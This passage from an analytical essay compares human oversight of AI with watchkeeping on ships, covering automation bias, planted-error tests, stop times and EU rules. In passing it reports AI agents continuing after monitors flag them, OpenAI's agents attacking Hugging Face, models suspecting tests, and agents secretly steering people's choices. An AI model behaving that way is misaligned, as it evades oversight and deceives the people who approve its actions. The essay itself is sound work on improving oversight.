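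Training the reviewer to catch more errors can't solve the problem here, because even a reviewer who catches every error does more harm than good if they still override 3 per cent of correct decisions. Sending the reviewer only cases flagged as suspicious works much better, although unflagged errors will get through.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people look for cues that something is wrong. This suggests that telling reviewers to be more careful may help less than expected, because if they become more suspicious without getting better information, they will catch more errors but also override more correct decisions. Better cues let them catch more errors without overriding more correct decisions.

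With these rates, the same reviewer would reduce total errors if the system erred in more than about 7 per cent of cases. If it erred in 10 per cent, review would cut the error rate to 8.7 per cent. If 93 per cent of accusations were wrong, as in Michigan, then out of 10,000 accusations the reviewer would cancel 3,720 false ones and mistakenly drop only 21 true ones. A company that has shown its reviewers are useful may therefore need to test them again after it improves the software.

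Errors also differ in how much harm they do. In the original example, the reviewer prevents 80 errors and creates 294, so the review is worthwhile if a system's error is more than about 3.7 times as harmful as a mistaken override. That is easy to believe when the system's error imprisons an innocent person and a mistaken override causes a delay, but harder to believe in medical diagnosis, where rejecting a correct cancer warning can kill the patient.

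Article 14's two-person check is designed for cases where acting on a false match is worse than missing a true one, because either reviewer can stop the action. If each reviewer independently rejects 40 per cent of false matches and 3 per cent of true ones, together they stop 64 per cent of the false matches and lose about 6 per cent of the true ones. The gain is smaller if both look at the same blurred image, as with two officers reading one display.

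Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, which is far more than most users should expect. If only one in 100 were unsafe, and people approved safe and unsafe requests at the same rates as in the experiment, then out of every 10,000 requests, those with the simplest screen would block 45 of the 100 unsafe ones and 825 legitimate ones. Those with the best screen would block 76 unsafe requests and about 1,400 legitimate ones. With either screen, people would block about 18 legitimate requests for each unsafe one.

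Leaking a company's invoices could easily be worse than delaying 18 emails, and in that case the better screen is worth the extra interruptions. For an agent that only renames files in a backed-up folder, approval probably does more harm than good. These figures also depend on people staying as alert when unsafe requests are rare as they were when half of them were unsafe. If people come to approve almost everything, they will block fewer legitimate requests but also miss more of the unsafe ones.

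## Which lessons from ships hold for AI

Most experiments on people who review AI are short, and the participants know that researchers are watching. The evidence from ships comes from people who supervised machines for years, usually with nobody checking on them. At sea, the person required by the rules is often inattentive or reacts too late to take over. The cause is the task of monitoring a system that mostly works, rather than anything peculiar to ships. People who oversee AI do the same task, so a law that requires only that a person be present will often produce oversight in name only.

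### How far the ship evidence goes

The word "often" is the weakest part of this argument, because defenders of crews can object that accident reports leave out successful watches and so give no failure rate. The canal experiment gives failure rates, but they varied enormously with the conditions.

The objection defeats the claim about how often watches fail, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim. Someone can be present without keeping watch, so a government can't determine from compliance records whether watches fail one time in ten or one time in a thousand. Compliance records would have the same limitation under an AI law that only required someone to be present.

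### Is the task to blame?

Some of the accidents had specific causes, such as drink or too small a crew. A more serious problem for the comparison with AI is that the autopilots on the Solong and the BBC Marmara did not avoid traffic or rocks. The officers had to do that themselves, rather than monitor a reliable system that did it for them. These accidents are good evidence about long, quiet watches, but only indirect evidence about supervising capable software.

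The rest of the evidence has to come from other fields. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that training alone does not prevent the bias. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a similar pattern across automated work, in which routine performance improves as automation increases, but people get worse at monitoring and at responding to failures.

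The ship studies did not measure whether people got worse at working unaided after automation was introduced, but a study in medicine did. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of colonoscopies at several centres that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures done without the AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after its introduction. Different patients or less effort might explain part of the fall, but it is what one would expect if doctors had lost practice.

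Light checking may also be sensible rather than careless. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and an error that gets through wastes ten hours, so a full check is worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeds 4.5 per cent. The study tested its predictions on an AI reviewer and has no direct evidence about people, but the reasoning could apply to anyone who checks mostly correct work.

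This objection changes the explanation more than the conclusion, because a reviewer with a good reason not to look still isn't overseeing anything. The reviewer may also leave out the time other people would lose. If the error wastes one hour of the reviewer's time and nine hours of somebody else's, the reviewer has a reason to check fully only when the chance of an error exceeds 45 per cent.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) disputes the more hopeful view that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. Shipping suggests another reason for doubt, since officers have had autopilots for generations and some still fall asleep while using them.

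### Do AI overseers keep a watch?

Only some of the people who oversee AI have a job like a night watch. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* points out that oversight can happen at different stages of a system's life, and that the overseer may be an expert in the subject or someone trained to spot AI failures. Like caseworkers, the experienced controllers in an air traffic control example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* do active work. They keep testing the AI, look for common errors across sectors, and decide when to use it.

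Figures from ships, such as takeover times, don't transfer directly to most AI oversight, but the lesson about rare errors does. When a system is usually right, approving without looking rarely causes harm, so the habit can grow unnoticed. Requiring a response to each case doesn't prevent this. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, even though every prompt needed an answer.

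People at the largest AI companies have mostly stopped keeping watch over the agents that work inside those companies. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. These reviewers are more like a ship's on-call engineer, who responds to alarms, than an officer keeping watch on the bridge.

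On-call engineers can usually rely on an alarm and a safe automatic response, but AI companies can't yet count on either. A monitor may share the blind spots of the agent it checks, and the agent may keep working after the monitor flags it. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the agent.

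### Do AI laws require only a person?

The EU's AI Act requires much more than a person's presence. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft because it made nobody responsible for the person and the system together. Providers had to design for oversight, but organisations using the system had no duty to train the overseer or give them authority. The final Act added such a duty, so the argument from ships, as first stated, does not apply to the Act, its most prominent target.

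What is still missing is evidence that the arrangement works. Gan and Gan observe that the Act does not specify how overseers stay competent once AI does the routine work. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. Even a competent person can't correct a decision that the software never sends them. The ship evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the original one. Naming a person or listing their abilities doesn't show that oversight happens, so somebody has to test it.

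### Which way the differences cut

A ship's officer must hold a licence and get minimum hours of rest. AI reviewers often face neither requirement, which makes it more likely that they are present in name only. Sharma (2025) proposes turning AI engineering into a profession in which basic errors on a life-or-death system would count as malpractice. This might produce better systems, but it covers the people who build them, not those who oversee them. Limits on reviewers' hours would be easier to introduce, and an office can change shifts far more easily than a ship at sea.

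A ship's officer also shares the danger. If people stop looking out even when their own lives are at risk, self-interest is unlikely to keep someone reviewing an AI's output alert. In some jobs, self-interest discourages people from overriding the system. Crootof and colleagues describe an algorithm that American doctors in many states must consult before prescribing opioids. Its maker insists that the score doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis. But doctors risk prosecution if they prescribe to a patient with a high-risk score, whereas the patient bears the pain if they wrongly refuse.

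When a ship runs aground, everyone can see it, and investigators publish a report. Someone who loses a benefit because of faulty software may never learn of the error, and then the reviewer doesn't either. AI systems can keep fuller records than a ship's bridge, but the volume can overwhelm investigators. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator, examined the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts to analyze. It had to delegate much of this work to AI agents that were often unreliable, and OpenAI redacted some of the figures.

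A ship moves slowly, whereas an AI agent may take thousands of actions before a person reads one. But an agent can often pause for as long as a reviewer needs, for example before making a payment, while a ship can't stop at once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, which found that 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

The obstacle to making AI systems wait for a human is mainly commercial. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. A company that removes these waits can work much faster, so regulators can't assume that AI systems will continue to run for only short periods without human input.

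The difference between ships and AI that most limits the lesson is that AI overseers may have no agreed right answer to check against, and measuring oversight requires some idea of what the overseer should have done. Nobody disputes that a collision is a failure, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that long texts and computer code often have no single correct version. Crootof and colleagues ask how anyone could verify that a reviewer protects fundamental rights when people disagree about what is fair.

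This problem doesn't affect every case, since a payment to the wrong account is wrong by any standard. For contested decisions, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests a partial solution, which is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The organisation can then see how often reviewers change their answers to match the machine's, which indicates how much of the judgement is theirs but not whether it is right.

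An AI model may also suspect that it is being tested, as Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence for an AI model than for a ship's radar.

### Who has borrowed from transport before

Legal scholars and engineers have made this comparison for years, mostly using aviation, railways and nuclear power rather than merchant shipping. Meg Leta Jones urged policymakers to treat people and machines as interdependent, as system engineers had learned to do three decades earlier. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws lessons about whole systems from disasters such as Three Mile Island, because reliable components alone do not make a system safe.

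Crootof and colleagues found a detailed model in American rules for equipment that automatically stops trains to prevent accidents. Designers must keep the driver actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give adequate warning before the driver has to act, and explain what the automation did and why. These requirements are much more specific than the MASS Code's call for "ample time".

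American rail rules also require companies to record their assumptions about human performance in a form they can compare with experience. A similar rule would be useful for AI because nobody would need to know in advance how good reviewers are. A vendor that expects reviewers to catch nine errors in ten would have to record that, and the first audit might show that they catch four. Crootof and colleagues caution that such regulation is expensive and comes from fields where failures kill people. That is a good reason to exempt software that spots fake hotel reviews, but not facial recognition used by the police.

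Gan and Gan draw on rules that require recent practice. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter, or else complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. The operator must also pass an operating test every year. The annual test matters most, because a count of shifts is another measure of presence.

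Their mathematical model shows why such rules matter more when the software is good. In one example with invented figures, an organisation with a weaker automated checker catches 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75 per cent when it first fails. With a better checker, the organisation catches 99.3 per cent, but it stops practising and catches only 21.5 per cent when the checker fails. The better checker may still be worth having if it rarely breaks down. But an organisation that tests its reviewers only while the software is working would choose the better checker without seeing the risk.

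### Requirements that someone can test

The steps from being aboard to being able to act also apply to AI. The table pairs each step with a ship rule, an AI counterpart and something to measure.

| Step | Ship rule | AI counterpart | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the post | A qualified officer on the bridge | A competent reviewer who receives the risky cases | Cases per reviewer per hour; share of risky cases that reach a person |
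| Attentive | Minimum rest, a lookout with no other duties, a watch alarm | Breaks, rotation and no other work during review | Share of planted errors caught, early and late in a shift |
| Informed | The incoming officer confirms position, traffic and faults | A reviewer who sees the evidence and regularly works without AI | Share of planted errors caught without the AI's help |
| Able to act in time | An override that works immediately | A stop control that also cancels actions waiting to run | Time from error to stop, compared with the time until harm |
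| Authorised | Nobody may prevent the master from taking a safety decision | A right to override without permission or punishment | Share of overrides that an independent check upholds; what later happens to people who refuse |

Fields outside AI have long used planted errors. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images, and that clinical laboratories must test samples whose correct results only the examiners know. *EduPanel* (2026) tried the method on experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors (55 per cent of the largest but only 29 per cent of the smallest) and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the correct ratings.

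Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review what AI companies' internal monitors flag. Apollo Research, where they work, has however tested two companies' automated monitors with planted failures. Companies therefore know more about how well their software checks agents than about how well their staff do.

Testing whether a reviewer catches rare errors takes a long time. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors has about a 5 per cent chance (0.9<sup>29</sup>) of catching 29 in a row, so an unbroken run of 29 is fairly strong evidence that the reviewer does better than 90 per cent. With one planted error in every 200 cases, that run takes 5,800 cases, or nearly 12 working weeks at 100 cases a day. Planting errors more often would shorten the test, but it would make them less rare and the job easier. Pooling the results of ten reviewers would cut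 the time to six days, but could hide a reviewer who never looks.

Tests with planted errors will probably overstate how well reviewers perform, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. They also cover only mistakes that somebody thought to plant. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies also record whether a person reviewed each output, what defects were found later, and how long it took to find them. If reviewed work has as many defects as similar unreviewed work, the review is achieving little.

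Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff. That could harm safety as well as fairness, because a reviewer who fears dismissal for missing an error can reject everything. An organisation should also count wrongly rejected cases, and keep individual scores out of decisions about pay.

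A lack of overrides is evidence of poor reviewing only if the machine errs often enough. If it errs once in 10,000 cases, a perfect reviewer has a 95 per cent chance of finding nothing to override in 500. If it errs in 2 per cent of cases, that reviewer should find about ten errors in 500, so a record with no overrides is strong evidence that the person is not reviewing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, which is too strong when errors are very rare.

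More overrides are not always better, either. Crootof and colleagues recall that the captain of the American warship USS John McCain distrusted its navigation system after repeated glitches and often used a backup manual mode, which switched off safeguards that might have prevented the ship's later accident. Counting how many overrides an independent check upholds would help distinguish good judgement from distrust.

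Companies could easily measure how many cases each reviewer gets, but a system's accuracy doesn't predict that workload well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. Reviewers also need spare capacity for incidents. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept to 50 a week, the last flag would wait almost two years. A company would surely review faster in an emergency, but it should show beforehand how much faster.

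The time it takes to stop an agent can also be measured, as OpenAI's incident shows, but one case is not enough to judge performance. A drill could time each stage separately. If the delay comes after a person has started looking, hiring more people to watch will not help much, but letting the first reviewer stop the run might.

Authority is harder to test. Christensen and colleagues describe a 2024 draft of the MASS Code that let only the master change the voyage plan. Pistillo and colleagues similarly want AI companies to list the decisions that only people may authorise, and to plant flawed proposals to see whether those people reject them. They cite a trial in which AI agents secretly promoted one option and people chose it 86 per cent of the time. Approval from someone so easily steered would satisfy a rule requiring human approval without adding much judgement.

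The list of measures leaves out protection for people who refuse. As with ships' masters, a legal right to refuse may not be enough. To help show whether protection works, an AI company could report how often reviewers who stopped or overrode a system later lost their jobs, bonuses or assignments, compared with reviewers who had not intervened. The numbers at one company would be small, so a regulator would have to combine several companies' figures over a few years.
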